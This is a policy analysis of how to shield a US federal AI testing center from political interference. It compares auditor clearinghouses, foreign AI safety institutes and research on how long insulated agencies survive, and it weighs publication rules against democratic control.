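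Free access to models would remove part of the cost of outside evaluation. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models are expected to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A similar American rule would also have to specify who can see the results. Under the draft Great American AI Act, auditors would send their reports to the US center. Unless the law also required a public version, officials could hold back those reports too.

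### The clearinghouse proposal

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 28 September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse for AI audits. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors and accredit those that met them. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to fund the auditors. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer, so a developer could no longer hire the firm most likely to give it a good report.

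Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI audit is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, so the improvement might be smaller.

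Garcia and Siegel Singh made their proposal partly because they expect the *Slaughter* ruling to erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. They want Congress to make sure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors. Their proposal would help because no official would write the audits. But the clearinghouse would be federal, and the president could probably dismiss its head because accrediting companies probably counts as executive power.

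Financial auditing has a similar arrangement. A nonprofit board oversees the firms that audit public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board. In July 2025 the SEC's chair asked the board's chair to resign, and she did. A hostile clearinghouse head could withdraw accreditation from critical auditors or give them little work. Congress could make that harder by requiring the clearinghouse to assign auditors at random and publicly explain every withdrawal.

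The opt-in fee has the same weakness as a fee for voluntary testing at the US center, since developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests instead that an independent nonprofit manage a pooled fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor. The White House couldn't replace the nonprofit's director. But the nonprofit would have no legal power over developers, so it would still depend on their contributions and goodwill.

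### States and allied governments

State bodies mostly collect information and don't test models. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which is due to publish yearly anonymized summaries from 2027. Such reports could reveal that something went wrong even if every federal office stayed silent. New York and Connecticut have also passed AI laws. Congress could override these state laws, however, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

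Allied institutes are the only evaluators on this list that already test frontier models with a government's resources. H.R. 9363 would let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes outside adversary countries. If Britain's institute tested the same model, it might be able to publish a finding that American officials had suppressed.

An administration that wanted to silence a foreign evaluator could cut off its access to the model. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models applied to all foreign nationals, even Anthropic's own employees in the United States, so on paper they seem to have covered British testers too, unless the department made an exception. Britain might also hesitate to publish a finding that would anger its closest intelligence partner.

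### Several evaluators instead of one

The argument for several evaluators is that a president would have to silence all of them. Suppose three evaluators each had a 60% chance of getting a serious finding published. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or about 94%

But all three evaluators need the developer to give them access. Suppose a single decision, such as a developer's refusal, blocked all three a quarter of the time, and each otherwise had an 80% chance of publishing. Each evaluator's overall chance would still be 60%, but the chance that at least one published would fall to about 74%. A legal duty to admit outside testers would raise that chance much more than a fourth evaluator, which would add almost nothing.

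Several evaluators would also compete for the same people. *Ecosystem Requirements*, by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, cites a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible-AI experts and the supply. If Congress split 24 specialists among three offices, each might have only one or two people who understood biological risks. The offices could also spend months building nearly identical tests. Sharing the tests would save time, but then all three could make the same mistake.

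Some duplication is worthwhile because evaluation methods are still weak. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of interacting agents. If two teams get different answers, each can look for the other's errors. But officials can also quote whichever answer suits them. A small set of tests that every evaluator ran the same way would make that harder.

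Security is probably the strongest reason to limit the number of evaluators. Each additional organization with a copy of an unreleased model gives thieves another place to attack. Testers can reduce the risk by working remotely on the developer's computers, but then the developer can see their questions and may train the next model on them. For classified tests, one or two secure sites are enough. Other evaluators could run less sensitive tests remotely, as long as at least one of them was outside the executive branch and had a legal right of access that neither the developer nor the Commerce Department could withdraw on its own.

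## What legal footing do other countries give such bodies?

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, no legal right to test models and no special protection for its directors, yet it has more money and influence than the US center. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to models and fine developers. South Korea's law allows the government to run a safety institute but does not require it to, while Japan and Canada placed theirs inside existing public bodies. In these examples, the law mostly determines what an office can demand from companies, while its budget and influence depend more on the politicians in charge.

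### Five arrangements compared

| Office | Legal basis | Who appoints and removes the head | Money | Powers | What new leaders could change without legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | None of its own; part of a ministry | The ministry, under civil service rules | The ministry's budget, planned over several years and voted annually | Tests models by agreement and advises ministers | Name, tasks, leadership, budget and existence |
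| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with tasks from the AI Act | The Commission | EU budget, under a seven-year plan ending in 2027 | The Commission can demand documents and access, restrict models and fine developers | Name, structure and leadership, but not the Commission's legal duties |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Not fixed in Article 12 | Public money, within the annual budget | Research and technical support; the science minister enforces the law | Leadership, budget and probably whether it operates at all |
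| Japanese AI Safety Institute | None of its own; part of a public agency | The agency, whose president the industry minister appoints | The agency's budget, including annual state grants | Develops test methods and guidance | Tasks, leadership and existence, but not the host agency's |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | None of its own; part of a ministry | The ministry | C$50 million over five years, subject to annual votes | Research, and testing by agreement | Almost everything, though research contracts may take time to end |

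The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, which is still in force. The Commission adopted the decision without a vote in the European Parliament. The office belongs to the Commission's digital department and follows that department's annual management plan, according to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*.

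The Commission's enforcement powers come from the AI Act, which the Parliament and the member states' governments passed later in 2024. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, require the developer to hand over documents, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

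But the Act defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 tells the Commission to entrust this work to the office, "without prejudice to" the Commission's freedom to organize itself. A new Commission could therefore rename the office, split it up or replace its director, but it would still have to supervise the models. By contrast, H.R. 9363 protects the US center's existence but gives it no power over companies. Congress could borrow the European approach by giving the duty to test models to the commerce secretary as well as the center, so that bypassing the center wouldn't end the duty.

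On paper, South Korea comes closest to what American supporters of a statute want. The safety institute kept its own article when the National Assembly amended the AI Basic Act in January 2026, according to the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). But Article 12, as first passed, says only that the science minister *may* operate an institute and that the government may fund it within the budget. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, a US government summary, accurately describes this as establishing "legal grounds" for an institute. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* confirms that the minister is responsible for both enforcing the Act and operating the institute.

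The institute has already survived a change of power. It opened in November 2024 at a state-funded research institute, under President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and an opponent won the June 2025 election. The AI Basic Act took effect only in January 2026, so the institute went through that transition without a statute in force, much as the American one had a few months earlier.

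Japan's industry ministry launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. The agency has its own statute, and the law limits the grounds on which a minister can dismiss its president, but the institute has neither protection. Japan's 2025 AI law, as published by Japanese Law Translation, has chapters on a national plan and a strategic headquarters but none on the institute.

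Japan's AI Safety Institute may get more protection from its many partners. Its organization chart (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025) shows 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies, with a council led by the Cabinet Office reviewing policy. If one ministry lost interest, others would still have a reason to keep the institute. But a test with awkward results might have to get past many officials.

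Canada's AI safety institute belongs to the innovation ministry. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* says that the ministry pays for some of the research through an agreement with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a nonprofit. If the ministry closed its own office, those researchers would keep their jobs, but the nonprofit would need new money. BABL AI's *Canada Launches National AI Safety Institute to Address Risks and Build Trust* reports that the institute's C$50 million in funding covers five years. If that period began with the fiscal year in April 2024, the money will run out in March 2029, about seven months before the next scheduled federal election. A new government could then end the office by not renewing its expired funding.

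When the Canadian institute launched in November 2024, a senior official told The Logic that the government hadn't decided whether to test models before release. With funding of about C$10 million a year, the institute would struggle to do much of this testing.

### Britain's promised statute

Before the 2024 election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concerns that some developers had refused the institute early access to their models, and called on the next government to name them. The Labour government elected that July went further and promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

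Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told AI executives that the bill would also turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", eWeek reported. In Britain that usually means a body that a ministry funds but its own managers run from day to day. The government also told a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. But it never published the bill, so nobody outside government knows how long the director would have served, who could have dismissed them, or whether the institute could have published its findings without permission.

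Instead, Kyle changed the institute without legislation. In February 2025 he replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, four months before Lutnick made a similar change in Washington. In a letter held by the UK Parliament, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and had launched a team on criminal misuse to work with the interior ministry. These changes may well have been sensible, but he could have ordered worse ones just as easily.

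By the summer, the government had moved away from the promise. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). When a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions in October, the government emphasized the institute's research.

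In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and called for a single AI regulator. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that the committee wanted this regulator to be independent, established by statute and able to impose sanctions. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also presented his own bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo's (2026) *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the government refused to support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

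The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party. The report praises the institute but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or any action when the government and a developer disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under its proposal, a new regulator, separate from the institute, could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

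In 2024 Kyle promised to make the institute itself more independent, whereas the 2026 committees mainly want an independent regulator alongside it. Such a regulator would need good tests, which would give it a reason to defend the institute's budget. But if the bill didn't also require the institute to exist and publish, ministers could cut it or silence it. The regulator would then have to rely on developers' evidence or hire its own testers.

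Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so an answer is due by mid-January 2027. No bill seems to have appeared by the end of November.

### Why it does well without one

In Britain, only the government can propose public spending, and MPs almost never reject its requests, so a prime minister who wants a large AI testing institute can get one funded. The White House can't do the same for the US center, whose regular budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

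Britain also has fewer other ways to influence developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. The US government could restrict Anthropic's models while largely ignoring its own testers. British ministers would find that harder, so a technical team that developers trust is probably worth more to them. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had fixed "a large number" of vulnerabilities the institute found before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

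The institute's staff are close to people in power. Transformer reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete, one of its current directors, advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI, which evidently didn't disqualify him under Labour.

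At the end of November 2026, de Zoete and his fellow director warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The institute published the letter at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The US center probably couldn't have had the same effect in 2026, when officials wouldn't let it publish most of its evaluations.

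Still, the British record is weak evidence against statutory protection. The institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, but all three wanted it, so nobody has seen what happens under one who doesn't. Even Burnham said he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in his cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A successor who was harder to persuade could ignore the directors' next letter, and no law would require anyone to publish it.

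The institute's place in government is also unsettled. By September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was addressing the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In late November, the institute's website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. British prime ministers can reorganize ministries without a new Act of Parliament, and the offices inside a ministry move with it.

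The British case is evidence against the idea that a statute would make the US center strong. H.R. 9363 wouldn't give it the equivalent of a prime minister's attention or an eightfold budget. A statute would be most useful once such support was gone.

### What doesn't carry over to Washington

The same statute would offer much less protection in Britain than in the United States. Britain could create a statutory institute within months, but the next government could abolish it almost as quickly. A government with a Commons majority can repeal any Act by a simple majority, and the House of Lords can usually delay repeal by only about a year. In the United States, the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto make repeal much harder. Those hurdles are also why the American bills keep failing.

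Ministers would still need time and attention to abolish a British body set up by statute. In August 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, a statutory body that oversaw the auditing of local councils. This required an Act, and the commission didn't close until March 2015. A similar delay could keep an AI institute open for an entire parliamentary term, though good staff would probably start leaving as soon as the closure was announced.

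Ministers also answer to Parliament more directly than American officials answer to Congress. The MP who asked about statutory powers in July 2025 got an answer in eight days. Opposition members of Congress wrote to the administration about the US center in August 2026, but no reply seems to have become public. Ministers have to answer in public and can expect further questions, though even a fast answer can still be evasive.

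A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, while a British government brings in somewhat more than a hundred special advisers. A 2010 British law also generally requires ministries to hire civil servants on merit through open competition. British technical staff therefore have some protection that an American office would need to get from its own statute, although ministers can still close their team.

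Parliament could also protect the institute's head in a way that Congress probably can't after *Slaughter*. In 2010 the British government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, and Parliament established it in law a year later. The finance minister needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. With a similar rule for the AI institute, MPs could stop a minister from dismissing its director over an unwelcome finding, unless the government was prepared to change the law.

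The US could try to imitate Britain's reliance on custom. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can still create an independent AI agency. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss its members only for cause, but acknowledges that nobody could enforce the promise. It might restrain a president who didn't want to be seen breaking his word, but Trump ignored even a legal duty to give notice when he dismissed the inspectors general.

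## Do insulated agencies last, and what does insulation cost?

A president can break a promise not to dismiss officials, and a British minister can close an office that wasn't established by statute. Most proposals for the US center therefore assume that legal protections work better than custom. Since 1946, American agencies with legal protection from the president have lasted longer than others, which gives that assumption some support, although part of the reason is probably that they had stronger supporters. But survival isn't the center's main problem, and some kinds of insulation could make it less accountable, slower to change and easier to ignore.

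### How often the government closes agencies

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) examined 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, taken from the official directory, the United States Government Manual. By the end of 1997, the government had closed 251 of them (59%). This contradicted a long-held belief among political scientists that government agencies almost never close.

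Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered an agency's risk of closing in a given year, if it was still open at the start of that year. His model multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each feature of the agency or its political surroundings:

risk = baseline risk × e^β

Agencies that Congress created by statute had roughly half the risk of agencies that the executive branch created by itself (β = −0.73, and e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48). A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised the risk by about 67%. Unified government, in which one party holds both the presidency and Congress, roughly doubled it.

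The US center began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress, but by late January 2025 the president was a Republican and Republicans controlled Congress. By Lewis's estimates, those two changes together made closure about three times as likely. The center survived, and the return of divided government in January 2027 should roughly halve the risk.

These estimates are a rough guide to the center's prospects. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small for the directory, so he might have excluded the center. He also didn't count an agency as closed if it only changed its name. Nothing that happened to the center from 2025 to 2026 would count as a closure in his data.

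### How much longer insulated agencies lasted

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) studied almost the same agencies to see whether protection from the president helped them last. He compared agencies with and without each of five kinds of protection, holding other features constant.

| Protection | Share of agencies that had it | Estimated difference in survival |
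|---|---|---|
| Statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to last 50 years |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60% lasted 50 years, against 20% of others |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | About 35% lasted 50 years, against 25% of others |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | 5% | More than twice as likely to last 50 years |
| Exemption from the president's power to reorganize agencies | Not stated | Large, but only one such agency closed, so the estimate is unreliable |

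Fixed terms had the weakest effect, and the evidence for it only just met a lenient statistical test. Without fixed terms or party limits, agencies with a board were less durable than those with a single head.

H.R. 9363 has nothing like the budget exemption. Agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House budget office, which can cut them before Congress sees them. A few, such as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, send theirs to Congress at the same time. Congress could give the center the same right, so that lawmakers would know if the White House had asked for less than the center needed. But the 39 exempt agencies also include Amtrak and other government corporations, many with their own income, so the exemption probably only partly explains why they have lasted so long.

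Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) explains when politicians insulate agencies and gives the National Transportation Safety Board as an example. According to a later test of his work, Lewis also found that agencies outside existing departments were less likely to close. The center, by contrast, is part of an agency within a department.

An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) assumes that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional public failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait for evidence. The risk should therefore be low at first, rise as failures accumulate, and fall once the worst agencies have gone. Data on 395 agencies fitted this pattern. In one analysis the risk peaked at around five years, though it was about as high in the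 second year, and in smoother models it peaked between five and 12 years. The center will turn five in November 2028, about ten weeks before the next president takes office.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that the government closed fewer agencies when budget deficits were high, because closing an agency costs money in the short term. This gives the center little protection, since an administration that wants to save money can leave posts empty instead.

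### Stronger supporters, or stronger laws?

Supporters strong enough to win legal protection for an agency can probably also defend it later. To see how much this could distort the results, suppose Congress creates 200 agencies, half of them with strong supporters. It insulates 60 of those 100 and 20 of the other 100. Suppose 70% of the well-supported agencies survive and 30% of the rest, whether or not Congress insulated them.

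Then 48 of the 80 insulated agencies (60%) survive, compared with 52 of the 120 others (43%). Insulation appears to raise the survival rate by 17 percentage points even though it had no effect.

Lewis tried to deal with this by accounting for each agency's work, its size and whether the parties shared power when it began. But he acknowledged that he had no direct measure of each agency's support from the groups it served. His results show that protected agencies tend to last longer, and they make it plausible that protection helps. They don't show how much longer the center would last if Congress passed a statute without also giving the center stronger supporters.

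Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, reduced the problem by studying 63 organizations that all began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, during the same economic crisis and under a Democratic Congress. By 2007 only 16 were left. The organizations that Congress created by law had existed for an average of 37 years, and the others for 23. Those with a sunset clause averaged 22 years, compared with 30 for those without one. These are simple averages, and some of the organizations were emergency programs that nobody expected to last. The researchers concluded that design matters, but that its effects change as an organization ages and that adaptability matters just as much.

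Their most useful finding for the US center is that a Democratic president and Congress ended 83% of the organizations that closed, even though Democrats had created them. The center has likewise faced most of its trouble in the middle of a presidency rather than at a change of party.

Good performance may not do much to protect an agency either. In Britain, missing performance targets did not make government agencies more likely to close between 1989 and 2012. Ministers were more likely to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up. Financial independence gave agencies some protection from closure.

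Researchers also disagree about what counts as the end of an agency. A literature review by Kuipers et al. describes how different definitions affect the findings, and proposes studying agencies' "transitions" instead of whether they survive. That approach would suit the center better, because it has changed repeatedly without closing.

### What happened to protected agencies in 2025

All the American data on post-war agencies end in 1997, and later events suggest that a statute now protects an agency less than it used to. The Minority Business Development Agency, which helps minority-owned firms, is part of the Commerce Department, like the center. It operated for more than 50 years without a statute of its own before Congress gave it one in 2021. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to shrink it to the minimum the law required. A federal judge blocked the dismantling in May, but the agency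 still lost 51% of its staff that year, according to American University (2026).

The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984 to study and prevent conflicts, had much stronger protection. Its statute limited how many board members could come from one party and when the president could dismiss them. In March 2025 the administration dismissed most of the board anyway and took over the building. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, and an appeals court suspended that ruling in June. The institute's roughly 300 employees lost their jobs, got them back and lost them again, as PBS's *A year after Trump's DOGE cuts, workers whose lives were upended* (2026) describes.

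In both cases the law gave opponents of the cuts grounds to challenge them in court, which the center's staff don't have. But an office that depends on a few specialists could lose them long before a court reached a final decision.

### Weaknesses that opponents bargain for

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in his 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* that most agencies are not designed to work well. Supporters of a new agency need votes, so they have to bargain with opponents who can't stop the agency but can demand features that will make it slow, divided or easy to challenge.

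The Consumer Product Safety Commission is one of his examples. Under its 1972 statute, the commission usually had to invite outsiders, including industry groups, to draft a safety standard before it could write one itself. Congress dropped that procedure in 1981.

Several clauses in H.R. 9363, including optional publication, the developers' veto and the five-year expiry date, would be just as useful to someone who wanted a weak center. Most of them have a respectable purpose, and some may have come from the center's supporters. But they may also be part of the reason the committee vote was unanimous.

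Moe also thought that an agency's supporters weaken it themselves. They write detailed rules to limit what any future leader can do, because their opponents may one day control the agency. For AI testing, this could be worse than the bargaining. A statute that listed particular tests would stop a hostile director from dropping them, but it would also force a good director to keep running them after they had become too easy.

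*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) explains that political scientists generally expect politicians to insulate agencies when they fear losing power. Republicans are about to lose Congress, but they will keep the White House until January 2029, so protecting the center now would mainly restrict their own president. Democrats have more reason to want protection, but Trump can veto their bills. Lewis points out that a president may accept limits that will also bind his successors. Congress could therefore make a deal easier by delaying the strictest protections until the next president takes office.

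### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, chose the director for a six-year term. Because the office belonged to Congress, the president could neither dismiss the director nor cut the office's budget request. It published about 750 reports on subjects from missile defense to health care.

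Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Its leaders had tried to stay neutral, but some conservatives resented it for doubting Ronald Reagan's missile shield plan in the 1980s. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also thought OTA had moved too far into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on its board, led an effort to save OTA and won a vote in the House, but the final spending law provided only enough money to shut it down. It closed in September 1995.

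| Protection | Did OTA have it? | What difference it made in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes | None, because Congress never had to repeal it |
| Board split evenly between the parties | Yes | Gave it Republican defenders, but too few |
| Fixed term for the director | Yes | None once the office had no money |
| Independence from the president | Yes | None, because the threat came from Congress |
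| Money for several years | No | Could have delayed the closure |
| Companies or agencies that needed its work | Hardly any | Could have brought it more defenders |
| A second home for its staff | No | The experts scattered, though archives kept the reports |

The law that created OTA is still in force. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to restart the office, but the final spending law left the money out. A surviving statute can make an office easier to revive, but the office would still have to replace the staff it lost.

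OTA had good protection from the president and almost none from Congress. The US center is in the opposite position, since Congress has kept funding it while the White House has put pressure on it. Moving the center's work into the legislative branch would therefore protect it from the White House but expose it more to Congress. OTA also shows that a board balanced between the parties can offer little protection when one party has the votes to cut off funding.

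### Why elected officials should stay in control

The strongest argument against insulation is that people vote to change what the government does, and they can't change an agency that the president they elected can't redirect. AI testing involves political choices as well as technical ones, such as which dangers to spend money on and how much risk the public should accept. A protected office could damage a company or alarm the public with one report, and nobody voters can remove would be responsible for it.

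Insulation also favors whoever holds power when the law passes. If Congress had locked in the original institute's mission in 2024, Lutnick couldn't have dropped its work on discrimination and privacy. If Congress had instead locked in Lutnick's version of the mission a year later, a Democratic successor would have had to defend American companies against foreign regulation. Anyone who likes only one of those outcomes has reason to hesitate before giving either party that power.

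Lewis also warns that each additional insulated agency makes it harder for presidents to coordinate policy and answer to voters. He gives the example of Harry Truman, who as a senator in the 1930s wanted an independent commission to regulate the country's waterways because "Transportation should be no political football." As president, Truman found transport policy incoherent and came to support a single department under his own control.

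These are good reasons to reject an AI office that could set its own mission, raise its own money and ignore elected officials. They don't apply as well to a law that requires the center to publish its results. Members of Congress are elected too, and a later majority can change the law. Publication also gives voters more control over the government, because they couldn't have held anyone responsible for stopping the center's reports if the press hadn't found out.

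### Outdated methods and narrow circles

Politicians sometimes interfere with an office because it is doing poor work. If the law made the center's staff and methods hard to change, the center could keep running tests that no longer measured anything useful. The survival studies can't rule this out, because they measure how long agencies lasted, not whether they did good work.

Even without special protection, NIST can be slow to correct itself. In the early 2000s it recommended complicated passwords, and organizations around the world made people change theirs regularly. Researchers later found that people responded by choosing predictable passwords, but NIST didn't drop the advice until 2017, about fourteen years after giving it. A similar delay in correcting a bad test of whether a model can help build a weapon would be far worse.

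The center could also come to depend too much on the companies it tests. It needs their models, hires people who have worked for them, and may lose its own staff to them. Politicians are one of the few outside forces that can counter the influence this gives the companies. If insulation weakened political control without reducing the center's dependence on the companies, they could gain more power over the center than before.

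A small group of experts can have similar effects. Many researchers who test for catastrophic risks know each other and share assumptions about which risks matter most. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff opposed Paul Christiano's appointment to the institute because of his links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. Christiano's technical record was a good reason to hire him. But if he and like-minded colleagues could choose their own successors for 20 years, people with other views would have reason to distrust the results.

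Congress could reduce these risks without giving politicians control over individual tests. For example, it could require outside scientists, including some from universities and from fields such as consumer protection, to review the center's methods every two years. It could also require the center to stop using any test that no longer separates strong models from weaker ones.

### Independence or influence?

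An independent office is easier to leave out of decisions. Presidents tend to consult people they know and trust, and they may see a protected official as a rival or a possible source of leaks.

An unnamed White House official used a version of this argument to explain the planned move of three of the center's senior officials. The official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI, CNA reported. The move might improve decisions like the one in June on Anthropic's models. An expert in the same building could have told the president's advisers what the center knew about the models before they acted, while a careful report to Congress two months later would have come too late.

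The National Nuclear Security Administration, another insulated agency Lewis cites, also shows how distance can backfire. After security failures at the weapons laboratories, Congress created it in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department. In 2014 a congressional advisory panel concluded that the arrangement had failed. The agency and the department had duplicated each other's work, and the panel recommended putting the secretary clearly back in charge.

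Critics of closer ties worry that the White House could weaken the center's findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could carry out policy in the public's interest. The critics have a strong point, because the staff would report to two officials, one of whom, Cairncross, reportedly helped stop the center's publications in June.

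The British institute shows that being close to government doesn't have to silence experts, as long as the prime minister wants to hear from them. But the move would also take three senior people out of a very small office.

It would be better to lend the White House one or two experts for six months at a time, with a right to return to their jobs. They could explain test results and report back on what officials needed to know. NIST staff would still finish and sign each result before the White House saw it, so a later change would leave evidence. This wouldn't make the president listen, but it would answer most of the official's complaint about coordination without moving the center's leaders.

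### Protecting findings but not policy

Many supporters of the center would accept a compromise in which experts control the methods and findings, and elected officials decide how to respond. The government already handles economic statistics this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics decides how to measure unemployment and publishes the figures on dates it announces in advance. Elected officials then decide whether to cut taxes or spend more.

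In August 2025, the compromise protected the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figures but not its commissioner. Trump dismissed her over weak figures, but they had already come out on schedule and stayed public. The bureau published the next month's figures on time too.

AI testing is harder to separate from policy. An unemployment rate follows a definition that economists have used for decades, while AI evaluators often have to decide what to measure as they go. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 5% of attempts. If an attacker can try 20 times, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is:

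1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%

Both numbers are correct, but the model looks fairly safe at 5% and dangerous at 64%. Choosing between them means deciding what kind of attacker to worry about, which is partly a technical question and partly one for security officials. The center could avoid some of the dispute by publishing the success rates for one, 20 and 100 attempts and letting officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

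The timing of publication causes a similar problem. Officials may have a good reason to hold back a report while a developer fixes a flaw, but an official who wants to avoid embarrassment can give the same reason. The law could allow a delay for repairs but set a fixed limit on its length, so that nobody would have to prove the official's motive.

The choice of which models and dangers to test is the hardest to assign. Elected officials should be able to set priorities for public money, and a president who is worried about Chinese models can reasonably ask for more tests of them. But if officials choose every subject, they can get the overall picture they want without changing any results. Congress could require the center to run a common set of tests on every leading model it can get access to, American or foreign, and let officials add more tests. The experts would need to update the common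 set as models improved, and outside reviewers could check that the experts weren't using the updates to push their own views.
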